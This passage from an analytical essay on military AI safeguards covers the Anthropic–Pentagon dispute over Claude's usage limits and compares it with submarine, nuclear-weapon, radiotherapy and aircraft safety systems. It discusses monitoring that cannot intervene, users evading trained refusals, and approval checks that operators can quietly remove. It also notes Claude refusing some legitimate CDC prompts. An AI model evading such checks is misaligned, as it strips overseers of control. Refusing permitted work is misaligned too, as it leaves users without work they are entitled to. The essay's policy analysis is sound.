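| Contract | Both parties by agreement, or the customer by changing supplier | No | A leak, a complaint or an audit |
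| Training | The developer, by supplying a new model | Sometimes, because users may find a way round it | Users see refusals, but a successful evasion shows up only in the logs |
| Surrounding software | Whoever runs the system | Yes, if its designers gave it that power | Alarms and logs, if somebody reads them |
| User's procedure | A commander, or anyone who skips it | Only if software enforces it | Usually an inquiry after the harm |

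Three safeguards limit the commercial version of Claude. Engineers train it to follow human values and intentions, monitoring software can detect harmful use and sometimes intervene, and customers sign a usage policy. Claude Gov is less limited. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts. The company also can't alter or switch off a model after delivery.

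The court therefore described the usage limits as purely contractual. In the terms used for weapons, they were advisory, since nothing technical would have stopped an officer from breaking the agreement and using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic would probably have learned of it from news reports.

Training seems like a stronger place for a limit, but it suits some limits better than others. A model can learn to refuse a request for a nerve-agent recipe because the harm is clear from the request itself. A limit on lethal autonomous warfare is harder to train because the model usually can't tell how its answer will be used. If it is asked whether the vehicle in an image is a missile launcher, the question is the same whether the answer goes to an analyst or straight to a drone.

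Safeguards that block requests can also block legitimate ones. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix this. A military headquarters under attack might not have time to deal with a refusal that would only delay work in an office.

The software around the AI model is the best place to enforce a rule that a person must approve each strike, because it records the officer's approval and sends the order. But the military or its contractor runs this software and can remove the approval check without telling anyone outside. A contract could partly address this by requiring the check and giving an independent inspector access to the logs. A breach would then leave evidence that someone outside the chain of command could read, and the supplier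 would have no say over operations.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon mainly argues that elected leaders and the officers under them answer for military decisions, that the law already limits what they may do, and that a company has no mandate to add further limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, said in a court declaration that its leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. If that is accurate, the arrangement was poorly designed, because most of the stresses in the Patriot and Aegis cases, such as lost communications and having only seconds to decide, would also prevent a timely call.

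Anthropic's main argument, which Amodei made in writing to Michael, is that its limits come from its understanding of how its models behave and fail. Amodei thought that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He accepted that the government makes military decisions, said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

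The limit on surveilling Americans raises a policy question, and even people who share Anthropic's view may prefer that Congress settle it. The limit on autonomous targeting raises a factual question, whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets alone, which a good test could answer. An independent office could measure the error rate and report it to commanders, which would show whether the contractual ban is needed. On the dispute as a whole, Kane and Chaudhry similarly find it problematic to leave such policy to companies, but they also think the Pentagon weakens its claim to be the only judge when it can't check what it buys. Worse, NSPM-11 rewards suppliers for asking for fewer limits while nobody can verify their products.

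### Two courts, two answers

Two courts heard the case because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes (Anthropic appeal brief, 2026).

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here". She left the Pentagon free to choose its own suppliers.

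On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, two to one. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk under a 2018 procurement law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised work.

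That fear seems to conflict with the evidence in California if it concerns a model already in service, which Anthropic can't change. It makes more sense for the next model, because the company could train a new refusal into it. Lin answered that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it, and that nothing in the record explained why those tests would miss such a change. If Kane and Chaudhry are right about the state of Pentagon testing, her answer is weaker than it looks. But then the Pentagon has the same problem with its eight other suppliers, whatever their contracts allow.

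Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence. For now, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

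### What Congress has heard and done

As company limits are phased out, "any lawful use" terms make the law the limit on military AI, and American law places few restrictions on autonomous weapons. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wrote to the armed services committees in June, points out that no federal law clearly stops an AI-enabled weapon from selecting and killing a person without real human control. The closest rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

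Five witnesses testified before members of the House on 16 September at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). They included staff of Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Most of them came from groups that campaign or do research on human rights and governance, so the panel was unlikely to argue for faster decisions.

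Intelligence officials have publicly set a goal of making 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour with the Pentagon's Maven system, according to Kane and Chaudhry. If each check took five minutes, that would require about 83 reviewers working without a break. A rule that requires human approval but sets no minimum time or evidence for it would let far fewer people approve the same number of decisions by spending much less time on each.

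The commission can hold hearings but cannot advance legislation, and no new law appears to have followed. The main bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), dates from 2 June, more than three months before the hearing. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed the steps senators were taking by July but thought important gaps remained in protecting civilians.

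Passing a law may also be easier than carrying it out. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 authorised a place to test AI safely, a team drawn from across the Pentagon to evaluate models, and a subcommittee to assign responsibility for overseeing them. By August the deadlines for all three had passed, and the Pentagon had set up none of them.

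## Comparison with submarines and nuclear weapons

The Pentagon has missed its deadlines for overseeing AI, but it has enforced much stricter safety rules on other equipment for decades. A US submarine may not dive to full depth until engineers have produced signed evidence that its hull and pipes will hold. A modern US nuclear weapon stays inert until it receives signals that an accident is unlikely to imitate. Both sets of rules followed accidents in which earlier checks were too weak.

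### The loss of USS Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people on board. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, his testimony to Congress as the admiral in charge of submarine safety requirements, gives the Navy's view of what happened:

1. A brazed pipe joint failed and seawater flooded the engine room. The crew could not reach the equipment that would have stopped it.
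2. Spray short-circuited electrical components, the reactor shut down and the boat lost propulsion.
3. The crew tried to surface by blowing compressed air into the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air froze and blocked the pipes.

Thresher had about 3,000 such joints. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the work did not delay the boat. Of those, 14% were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all. The inspection, an advisory safeguard, exposed a serious problem, but Thresher went to sea with some 2,850 joints that had not been tested with ultrasound.

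Investigators still dispute the cause of the Thresher's loss. USS Virginia Base's *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER* uses underwater sound recordings to argue that an electrical failure came first, not flooding. The dispute matters less for the design of safeguards than it seems, because either way the submarine lost propulsion and needed its ballast system to surface.

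The Navy had tested such systems only for a few seconds at shallow depth, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *What Did the Thresher Disaster Court of Inquiry Find*. When the court ordered a longer test on a sister boat at the pier, engineers found strainers and flow-restricting plates in the piping. The U.S. Naval Institute's *USS Thresher (SSN-593) Disaster* says senior officers already knew the system could not surface a boat that was flooding near its maximum test depth.

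Thresher had been at or near test depth at least 40 times, according to the U.S. Navy's *USS Thresher (SSN 593)*. That record made the danger easy to miss, but 40 safe dives can't rule out a risk as high as 7% on each dive.

### What SUBSAFE certifies

The Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could go, and in June 1963 it created the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE. The programme aims to keep water out and to get the boat back to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Engineers draw a boundary around all the structures, systems and components that matter to these two aims, and SUBSAFE's rules apply inside it.

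Within the boundary, the Navy certifies design, material, fabrication and testing. Each job must produce "objective quality evidence", such as a weld form or a pressure-test result, signed by the worker. Without it there is no certificate, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", as Sullivan put it. Independent reviewers check the records, and the Navy keeps them for the life of the submarine. If a mechanic later opens a pipe inside the boundary, the people who authorise, perform and certify the work must all sign for it.

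Three parties then have to agree. The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and compliance. The technical authority sets the engineering standards and alone can approve an exception to them. The safety office audits the work. Any of the three can stop certification until somebody resolves the problem, and a senior official makes the final decision. Eccles (2014), in a Navy talk on safety culture, calls this a "balanced separation of authorities". It prevents an official under pressure to deliver a boat on time from lowering the standard.

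SUBSAFE consists largely of procedures, which the Pentagon's safety standard ranks among the weakest protections. They are still binding because a submarine stays under restrictions until an official outside the crew lifts them. USS Gettysburg, by contrast, stayed on duty despite an order to keep its IFF working. SUBSAFE, which the Navy built with paper forms, comes closer to architecture-level accountability than anything in the military AI cases.

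The system still needed maintenance. In the mid-1980s, after component failures and poor audit results, a senior review group found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". Staff had begun to treat the standards as goals. By then, the Navy had set up the safety office as an independent organisation. It also makes staff listen every year to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

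### Sixteen losses and one

Sullivan told Congress that the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, and only one afterwards. That one was USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men and had no SUBSAFE certificate. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* omits Scorpion and credits the SUBSAFE programme with a perfect record.

The loss of Scorpion is weak evidence for SUBSAFE certification because its cause is not agreed. Scorpion was uncertified and sank, while the certified boats did not, but Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have addressed. IUSSCAA's *Why the Scorpion Was Lost* (2018), an acoustic analysis, attributes the loss to an explosion on board. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, the boat's fate was still a mystery after 30 years.

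The usual before-and-after comparison also overstates the programme's effect, because most of the 16 losses happened long before it began.

| Period | Years | Non-combat losses | Years per loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1915–1944 | 30 | 13 | 2.3 |
| 1945 to the loss of Thresher | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| After Thresher, to 2013 | 50 | 1 | 50 |

Safety had improved a good deal before anyone proposed SUBSAFE. If the risk had then stayed constant from 1945 to 2013, there would have been about a 6% chance of at least three of the four losses falling in the first 18 years. That is much weaker evidence than sixteen losses against one, and starting the last period just after a loss makes that period look even safer. Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired the programme's oversight committee, counts 50 years without the loss of a certified boat, but the Navy made other changes in those years too. It improved the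 boats' ability to recover from flooding and introduced its first rules on depth and speed in deep dives, according to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*.

The better argument for SUBSAFE comes from the first accident. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Was the Thresher Ready for Sea*, based on a volunteer team's study of more than 4,000 newly released pages, concludes that the programme could have prevented the loss. That conclusion is convincing because certification would have required evidence that the pipe joints were sound and a proper test of the ballast system, and the Navy had neither.

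### Always and never

A submarine with suspect pipes can stay in port, but nuclear weapons are harder to make safe because their owners also want them ready. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, describes the demand for a weapon that always goes off when ordered and never otherwise. The journalist Eric Schlosser calls this the "always/never" dilemma in Common Dreams' *Almost Everything in Dr. Strangelove Was True* (2014). A lock that needs a code from Washington protects against a rogue officer, but it could make the weapon unusable if an attack destroyed Washington before the code was sent.

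Early bombs carried little risk of accidental nuclear detonation because crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule until shortly before use. When a bomber carrying one of these bombs crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. But this method was too slow for responding to a feared surprise attack, and in the late 1950s the United States began fielding "sealed-pit" weapons, which contained all their components, including the nuclear material. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of accidental detonation negligible, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

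That confidence rested partly on guesswork. Sandia National Laboratories designs the weapons' electrical and safety systems, and its paper *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) explains that analysts assumed a fire would melt soldered joints and break the circuit. They also assumed that a short circuit would disable the weapon, when in fact it could cause further, unpredictable damage.

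### Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 on airborne alert broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell out. For one of them, the accident closely reproduced a deliberate attack:

1. The aircraft twisted as it broke up and pulled out a safety pin that the crew would normally have pulled from the cockpit.
2. As the bomb fell, its generator supplied power, its pressure switches operated and its parachute opened.
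3. The timer ran and the batteries came on.
4. When the bomb hit the ground, an impact switch sent the signal to fire.

A switch that the crew controlled from the cockpit was still set to "safe" and prevented the explosion. On the other bomb, whose parachute did not open, the impact turned the same kind of switch to "armed" but also damaged its contacts.

The switch was a built-in, binding safeguard, and it arguably worked. Sandia's engineers were not reassured, because it needed only a 28-volt signal. Aircraft ordinarily supply that voltage, and a damaged wire could deliver it. In a Sandia film that Wellerstein quotes, they mention some 30 incidents in which such switches had operated by accident. Parker Jones, a Sandia safety official, concluded that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). Counting four devices overstated the protection, because a fall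 from an aircraft would trigger several of them whether or not anyone had meant to drop the bomb.

### One in a million

US rules now limit the probability of a nuclear detonation before a weapon receives its enabling signals. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) gives the limits as one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million in any credible accident. The National Security Archive describes a standard from the late 1960s differently, as a yearly risk of no more than one in a million for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more.

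The two versions roughly agree. If 10,000 weapons each last ten years, the normal limit allows a yearly risk of

10,000 × 10⁻⁹ ÷ 10 = 10⁻⁶.

The United States had 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980, about one a year. If each accident had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear detonation, accidents would also add about one in a million to the yearly risk.

As with Patriot, testing can't confirm numbers like these. None of the 32 accidents caused even a partial nuclear explosion, but 32 accidents are too few to rule out a risk as high as about 9% per accident. Donnell concludes that designers have to build safety in, because no number of destructive tests could cover every possible accident.

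Nuclear weapon designers start by isolating the parts that cause detonation inside a barrier that keeps out stray energy. Energy for an authorised detonation enters through strong links, which are rugged mechanical devices that Sandia Lab News (2013) compares to vault doors. Each opens only to its own unique signal, a coded pattern that often has 24 steps. If each step had two options, a random sequence would have a 1 in 2²⁴ chance of matching, or about 1 in 17 million. Most strong links also lock after a wrong pattern. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (1992), a Sandia paper, describes the signal's purpose as communicating intent unambiguously, which a 28-volt signal could not do.

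No barrier can withstand every fire, so designers also include weak links, which are parts that the weapon needs to explode but that fail early in an accident. A common one is the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators. Its materials melt at a fairly low temperature, so a fuel fire ruins it before the barrier or the strong links fail. The weapon then becomes safe without any action by a crew or a computer.

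Nuclear weapons usually have two strong links in series. If each failed in one accident in 1,000, and the failures were independent, both would fail in one accident in a million. But if a single cause defeated both in just 1% of the cases where the first failed, both would fail in about one accident in 100,000, ten times the one-in-a-million limit. Designers therefore use two different mechanisms, although Plummer and Greenwood admit that lack of space sometimes limits their separation. According to Kevin Eyer, Gettysburg's sources of identification lacked this independence.

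A nuclear weapon that receives no valid signal stays inert, whereas a missing IFF reply pushed Patriot and Aegis crews towards firing.

### Locks for weapons already in service

Strong links guard against accidents, and coded locks against unauthorized use. In December 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases with the physicist Harold Agnew, who saw German pilots sitting in aircraft armed with American nuclear bombs. Only one American sentry, armed with a rifle, was there to stop them from using the bombs without permission.

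In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces, including those already deployed, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had estimated that this would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. The main type of lock, later called a permissive action link, sat on the weapon's arming line and kept the weapon inoperable without the right code. This added safeguard was binding because the normal route to detonation ran through it.

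Wiesner thought the locks would stop a deranged individual and deter troops from acting without orders in a crisis, but would not defeat an organised group that had seized a weapon.

In 1961 the Joint Chiefs saw no need for any change. State Department officials criticised the Chiefs' paper on the control of weapons in a memo that year and supported an "interlock". According to The President and the Bomb's *Atomic Stockpiles Memorandum* (2018), the officials feared that commanders under attack would use nuclear weapons "almost automatically". Kennedy's order applied only to weapons for NATO, and for years the Air Force and Navy kept the locks off weapons in their sole custody. They preferred to rely on discipline, psychological screening and a rule that two people must act together.

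Opponents of the locks raised two serious objections. The code might not arrive in wartime, and one general warned that a saboteur who understood the locks could disable the entire Minuteman missile force. Wiesner had a good answer to the first objection. He said that a headquarters that can send an order to fire can also send a code, and that in an emergency it could give the codes to officers in the field. The second objection was harder to answer, because any device that can block a weapon gives an enemy something to attack.

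American missiles and bombers did not get coded switches until the early 1970s. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that the launch code was 00000000 for years, which the Air Force denies, according to The Diplomat's *Dr. Strangelove and the Insane Reality of Nuclear Command and Control* (2018). Schlosser reports in Common Dreams that more than one source told him the same as Blair. If they are right, the lock was built to block a launch without the code but was useless in practice because every crew knew the code.

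The crew of a Navy Trident submarine needs a radio message to open the safes that lead to the launch keys. If an attack has destroyed Washington and no message comes, the crew can override this safeguard by cutting the safes open with a blowtorch. That takes time, and nobody could do it by mistake, whereas an officer may have overridden Patriot's launch block by mistake in 2003.

### Design, exposure and luck

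The lack of an accidental nuclear explosion is little evidence that strong links work, because most of the 32 accidents happened before engineers developed the first modern ones in about 1973. A combination of separate capsules, cruder switches and luck prevented a nuclear explosion in those earlier accidents. The Air Force also reduced the opportunities for accidents when it stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on constant alert after a crash in Greenland in 1968. The case for strong and weak links rests mainly on physics and component tests, and it is strong because engineers can measure the temperature at which a capacitor melts.

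The new designs also spread slowly. In 1974 Sandia told the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission that seven air-delivered weapon systems needed to be modified or retired. Its staff showed officials a board of burned and crushed components. The National Security Archive (2022), drawing on a history by the Sandia safety engineer William Stevens, reports that some officials were furious and that the response was "mostly delaying actions". Concerns about one short-range missile continued until 1990. After a senator and The Washington Post took up the issue, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney banned bombers on alert from carrying the missile in peacetime. In 1998 the oldest weapons still had no strong links, partly because their firing systems had no room for them.

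Blair (2014), reviewing Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, agrees that the demand for readiness overrode safety. Sandia's assessors were independent and technically right, but for years they could only advise. SUBSAFE's safety office can block certification, which is probably part of why the submarine programme acted on known faults faster than the nuclear weapons programme did.

### What military AI lacks

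Researchers on high-reliability organisations would stress the culture of the submarine and nuclear weapons programmes, and the Navy does work at its culture. But both programmes also had conditions that military AI would not gain from a change of culture alone.

| Condition | Submarines | Nuclear weapons | US military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow goal | Keep water out and be able to surface | No detonation without the right signals | "Appropriate" human judgement, for weapons only |
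| Independent authority | Three parties can each stop certification | Separate assessors, long without power to stop deployment | Testing office cut by about half; a board can waive some rules |
| Slow change | Work inside the boundary needs new evidence | Designs last for decades | New models within 30 days of release |
| Safe state | Port, or a depth limit | A weapon that no longer works | Postponing a planned strike, but nothing similar under missile attack |

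A narrow goal would be the easiest to set. "No strike on a building whose current use nobody has confirmed" is as specific as SUBSAFE's purpose, and an inspector could check whether it was followed. Creating an independent authority mainly takes money, staff and a legal power to refuse, so its absence is a political choice.

Both programmes change slowly, but neither froze everything, so their approach could suit software that improves every month. SUBSAFE applies only inside its boundary, and even its basic criterion changed 37 times in 11 years. Nuclear designers keep the number of safety-critical parts small. A targeting system could likewise put the date check, the officer's approval and the release of the strike order inside a small boundary that engineers certify and rarely alter. Developers could change the models outside it as often as they like. Any new connection that could bypass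 the boundary would also need certification.

Such a boundary could enforce only conditions that can be specified exactly in software, such as a date or a named approval. It could stop a model from releasing a weapon on its own, but it could not detect whether the model had mistaken a school for a barracks. Nobody can yet predict how a learned classifier will fail as reliably as engineers can predict when a capacitor will melt. The Republic of Agora (2025) similarly argues that decision-makers using AI in nuclear command need guarantees about the worst case, not just good average performance. Researchers have begun to prove such guarantees for some AI systems.

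## Comparison with aircraft and radiotherapy machines

SUBSAFE and nuclear weapon safety both suggest that engineers should specify safeguards early. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner fit this rule poorly, because their engineers built the faulty protection in from the start. The F-16 fighter jet also fits it poorly, because the US Air Force added an automatic safeguard to jets already in service, and it has saved at least a dozen pilots.

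### How the Therac-25 overdosed its patients

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons, which magnets spread to a safe intensity. For deeper tumours, it fired a beam with about 100 times the current at a target that converted it to X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes the basic hazard as a full-strength beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

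The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had earlier helped to develop the Therac-20. That machine had mechanical interlocks, which physically stop a machine from running in a dangerous state, and separate circuits to monitor the beam. Its computer only added convenience. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and left out some of the hardware protection, relying on software to do the same checks. One person wrote the program, starting from code for an older machine. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure.

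Investigators know most about the accidents at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. The first happened like this:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit. The software loaded the settings for an X-ray beam and began adjusting the magnets, which took about eight seconds.
2. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, typed "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were over.
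3. One routine moved the turntable to the electron position. The routine that controlled the beam looked for changes only while it set the first magnet, so it kept the X-ray settings.
4. The screen showed "beam ready". She started the treatment, and the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed an underdose.
5. She pressed "P" to proceed, and the machine fired again.

The displayed dose was far too low because the beam had overwhelmed the sensors that measured it. The operator could not see the patient because the video monitor was unplugged that day. The stop itself did not alarm her, because such stops were common. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Even at ten per working day, an operator would see about 2,500 harmless stops a year.

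The machine overdosed six patients in all. A typical treatment dose is about 200 rads.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | AECL's first explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | The fault that the clinic suspected was impossible |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | A faulty switch |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | The machine could not have caused the injury |
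| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Possibly an electrical problem |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 when engineers reproduced the fault | The editing fault |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | A second software fault |

Both Tyler patients and the last Yakima patient died of complications from their overdoses. The second software fault involved a counter that the program increased by one on every pass while it waited for the operator. The program checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not hold a number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator gave the "set" command on one of those passes, and the beam came on with the turntable still in the position for aligning the patient.

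The Therac-20 provides the best evidence of how much protection the missing hardware would have given, because its software contained the same editing fault. At the University of Chicago, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week whenever new students were learning to use it. Frank Borger, a physicist there, traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. The fault killed two people in Texas, but in Chicago it was only a nuisance because the protective circuits stopped the beam each time.

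### Adding the hardware back

After the Tyler overdoses, AECL first had clinics remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape its contacts open. This prevented one cause of overdoses but did not fix the counter fault. After the second Yakima overdose, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation. AECL then added a separate sensor for the turntable's position and a circuit that cut off the beam after one excessive pulse. The old software had taken about 0.3 seconds to cut it off.

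The position sensor and the pulse circuit protect against different accidents. At Tyler the turntable was in the correct position for electrons, so a position sensor alone would probably have detected no fault. At Yakima in 1987 the turntable was in a position that left no dose sensor in the beam, so the pulse circuit might have had nothing to measure. An independent consultant had recommended the position sensor in September 1985, before four of the six overdoses.

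Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, concludes that safety has to be built in from the beginning. The long repair supports her conclusion, since AECL issued its final plan in July 1987 and its engineers expected to be installing hardware until mid-1989. But the original software checks were also built in, and they failed. The safeguards that replaced them were added late but were much stronger, because they could stop the beam without relying on the program that had set it up.

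### A built-in function on the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines and mounted them higher than on the previous model, and in some conditions the aircraft tended to pitch up. A function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. According to Fortune (2020), MCAS was meant to make the aircraft feel exactly like earlier 737s.

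MCAS could act on data from a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down, and pushed it down again after the pilots had pulled it up. According to ASIS International, this happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, 157 of them on the Ethiopian flight.

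Boeing had early evidence of the danger. In a simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to a false activation, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, according to Courthouse News. In 2016, one employee asked about repeated activations and another questioned the use of a single sensor, CBS News reports. The rules did not require Boeing to share its simulator results with the FAA, the US aviation regulator. These findings come from the Democratic majority of a House committee, which had political reasons to criticize the regulator, but the single sensor and the repeated activations are not in dispute.

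Being built in made MCAS more dangerous in two ways. It controlled the stabiliser directly, so bad data moved the aircraft without anyone's approval. It also worked best when pilots did not notice it, because it was meant to make a new aircraft feel like an old one. The pilots' manual did not mention MCAS, and the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report* records that Boeing rejected an indicator light. In both crashes, crews had to work out what was happening amid multiple alarms. A separate box with its own switch and its own page in the manual would have been harder to overlook.

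MCAS could instead be called a bolt-on. It corrected the handling of an older design with new engines, and Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says* describes it as a software fix. Under either label, it was dangerous because it relied on a single sensor, could act repeatedly and was unknown to the crew.

Airlines stopped flying the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. According to KSL's *US House report*, the FAA required MCAS to use two sensors, among other changes, before the aircraft could return to service. The FAA lifted its ban in November 2020. A simple calculation can show what more sensors achieve if we assume that each one fails on one flight in 100,000, that failures are independent, and that any two failed sensors give the same wrong reading.

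| Arrangement | False activations per billion flights | Times the function switches off per billion flights |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10,000 | 0 |
| Two that must agree | 0.1 | 20,000 |
| Three, with the majority deciding | 0.3 | Almost 0 |

Real sensors are less independent than this, since ice can affect several at once. Even so, a second sensor removes nearly all the false activations, because the computer switches the function off when the two disagree. It can't tell which one is wrong. Pilots can fly with MCAS off, but a system that has to keep working after a fault needs the third sensor.

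### Taking over at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Such crashes cause 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. According to *Point Of Recovery*, an Air Force account in Airman Magazine, the system first prompts the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity and then returns control. The pilot can override it.

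Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. Putting collisions last makes sense because fighters fly low and dive at targets on purpose, and a pilot who got an unwanted climb in the middle of an attack would probably turn the system off for good. The system waits until the last instant to act, which keeps such climbs rare but leaves no time for a second attempt.

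The Air Force Research Laboratory tested the system on 103 flights and recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. From that record alone, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560. The tests measured whether the aircraft recovered, not how often it would pull up needlessly over years of ordinary flying.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest count of saves, 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the company also credits the system with saving an F-22 pilot in June 2020, which would make 13 aircraft and 14 pilots. Lockheed Martin helped develop the system. Its count is undated, so the current total may be higher. Counting a save requires judging what would otherwise have happened, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious, as in two cases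 from 2020. The software took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet, and the pilots woke during the climb and helped with the recovery.

Other forces are now adding the ground collision avoidance system to aircraft they already fly. The US Navy will begin fitting it to two of its carrier jets, the Super Hornet and the Growler, according to Aviation Week. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December that Israel's F-16s will get it soon.

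### What separates the successes from the failures

The three systems differ much more in how they worked than in when engineers added the protection.

| | Therac-25 as sold | MCAS as sold | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from the thing guarded | The program that set up the beam also checked it | Nothing checked the sensor | Makes its own prediction, whatever the pilot does |
| Redundancy | Fewer hardware interlocks than the Therac-20 | One sensor | The pilot first, then the software |
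| Action by default | Often a pause that one key could end | Yes, repeatedly | Yes, once time has nearly run out |
| False alarms | Up to 40 on some days | One failed sensor was enough | Rare by design |
| Tested limits | Analysis left out programming errors | Pilots took ten seconds, not the assumed four | 1,670 test recoveries |

Acting by default helps only if a safeguard also has the first two properties. MCAS acted by default, but it relied on a single sensor, so acting by default made the aircraft deadlier. When the data is bad, a binding safeguard is worse than an advisory one, because a warning leaves the pilot in control.

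Advisory safeguards can also work very well in the right conditions. The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2026) credits terrain warnings with a 98% fall over two decades in airline crashes of the kind that Auto GCAS prevents. Other improvements probably contributed, but the fall is too large to dismiss. Airline crews are awake, usually have time to climb, and have no reason to dive at the ground. The same warnings have worked less well in smaller aircraft. Between 2017 and 2025, 38 turboprops and private jets had such accidents, killing 114 people, and NBAA is surveying pilots about why they don't always comply with the alerts.

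Three cases can't establish which property matters most, particularly since such clear examples may not be typical. The Therac-20 is the strongest evidence that independence matters, because it ran the same faulty code as the Therac-25 but had separate protection and injured nobody.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

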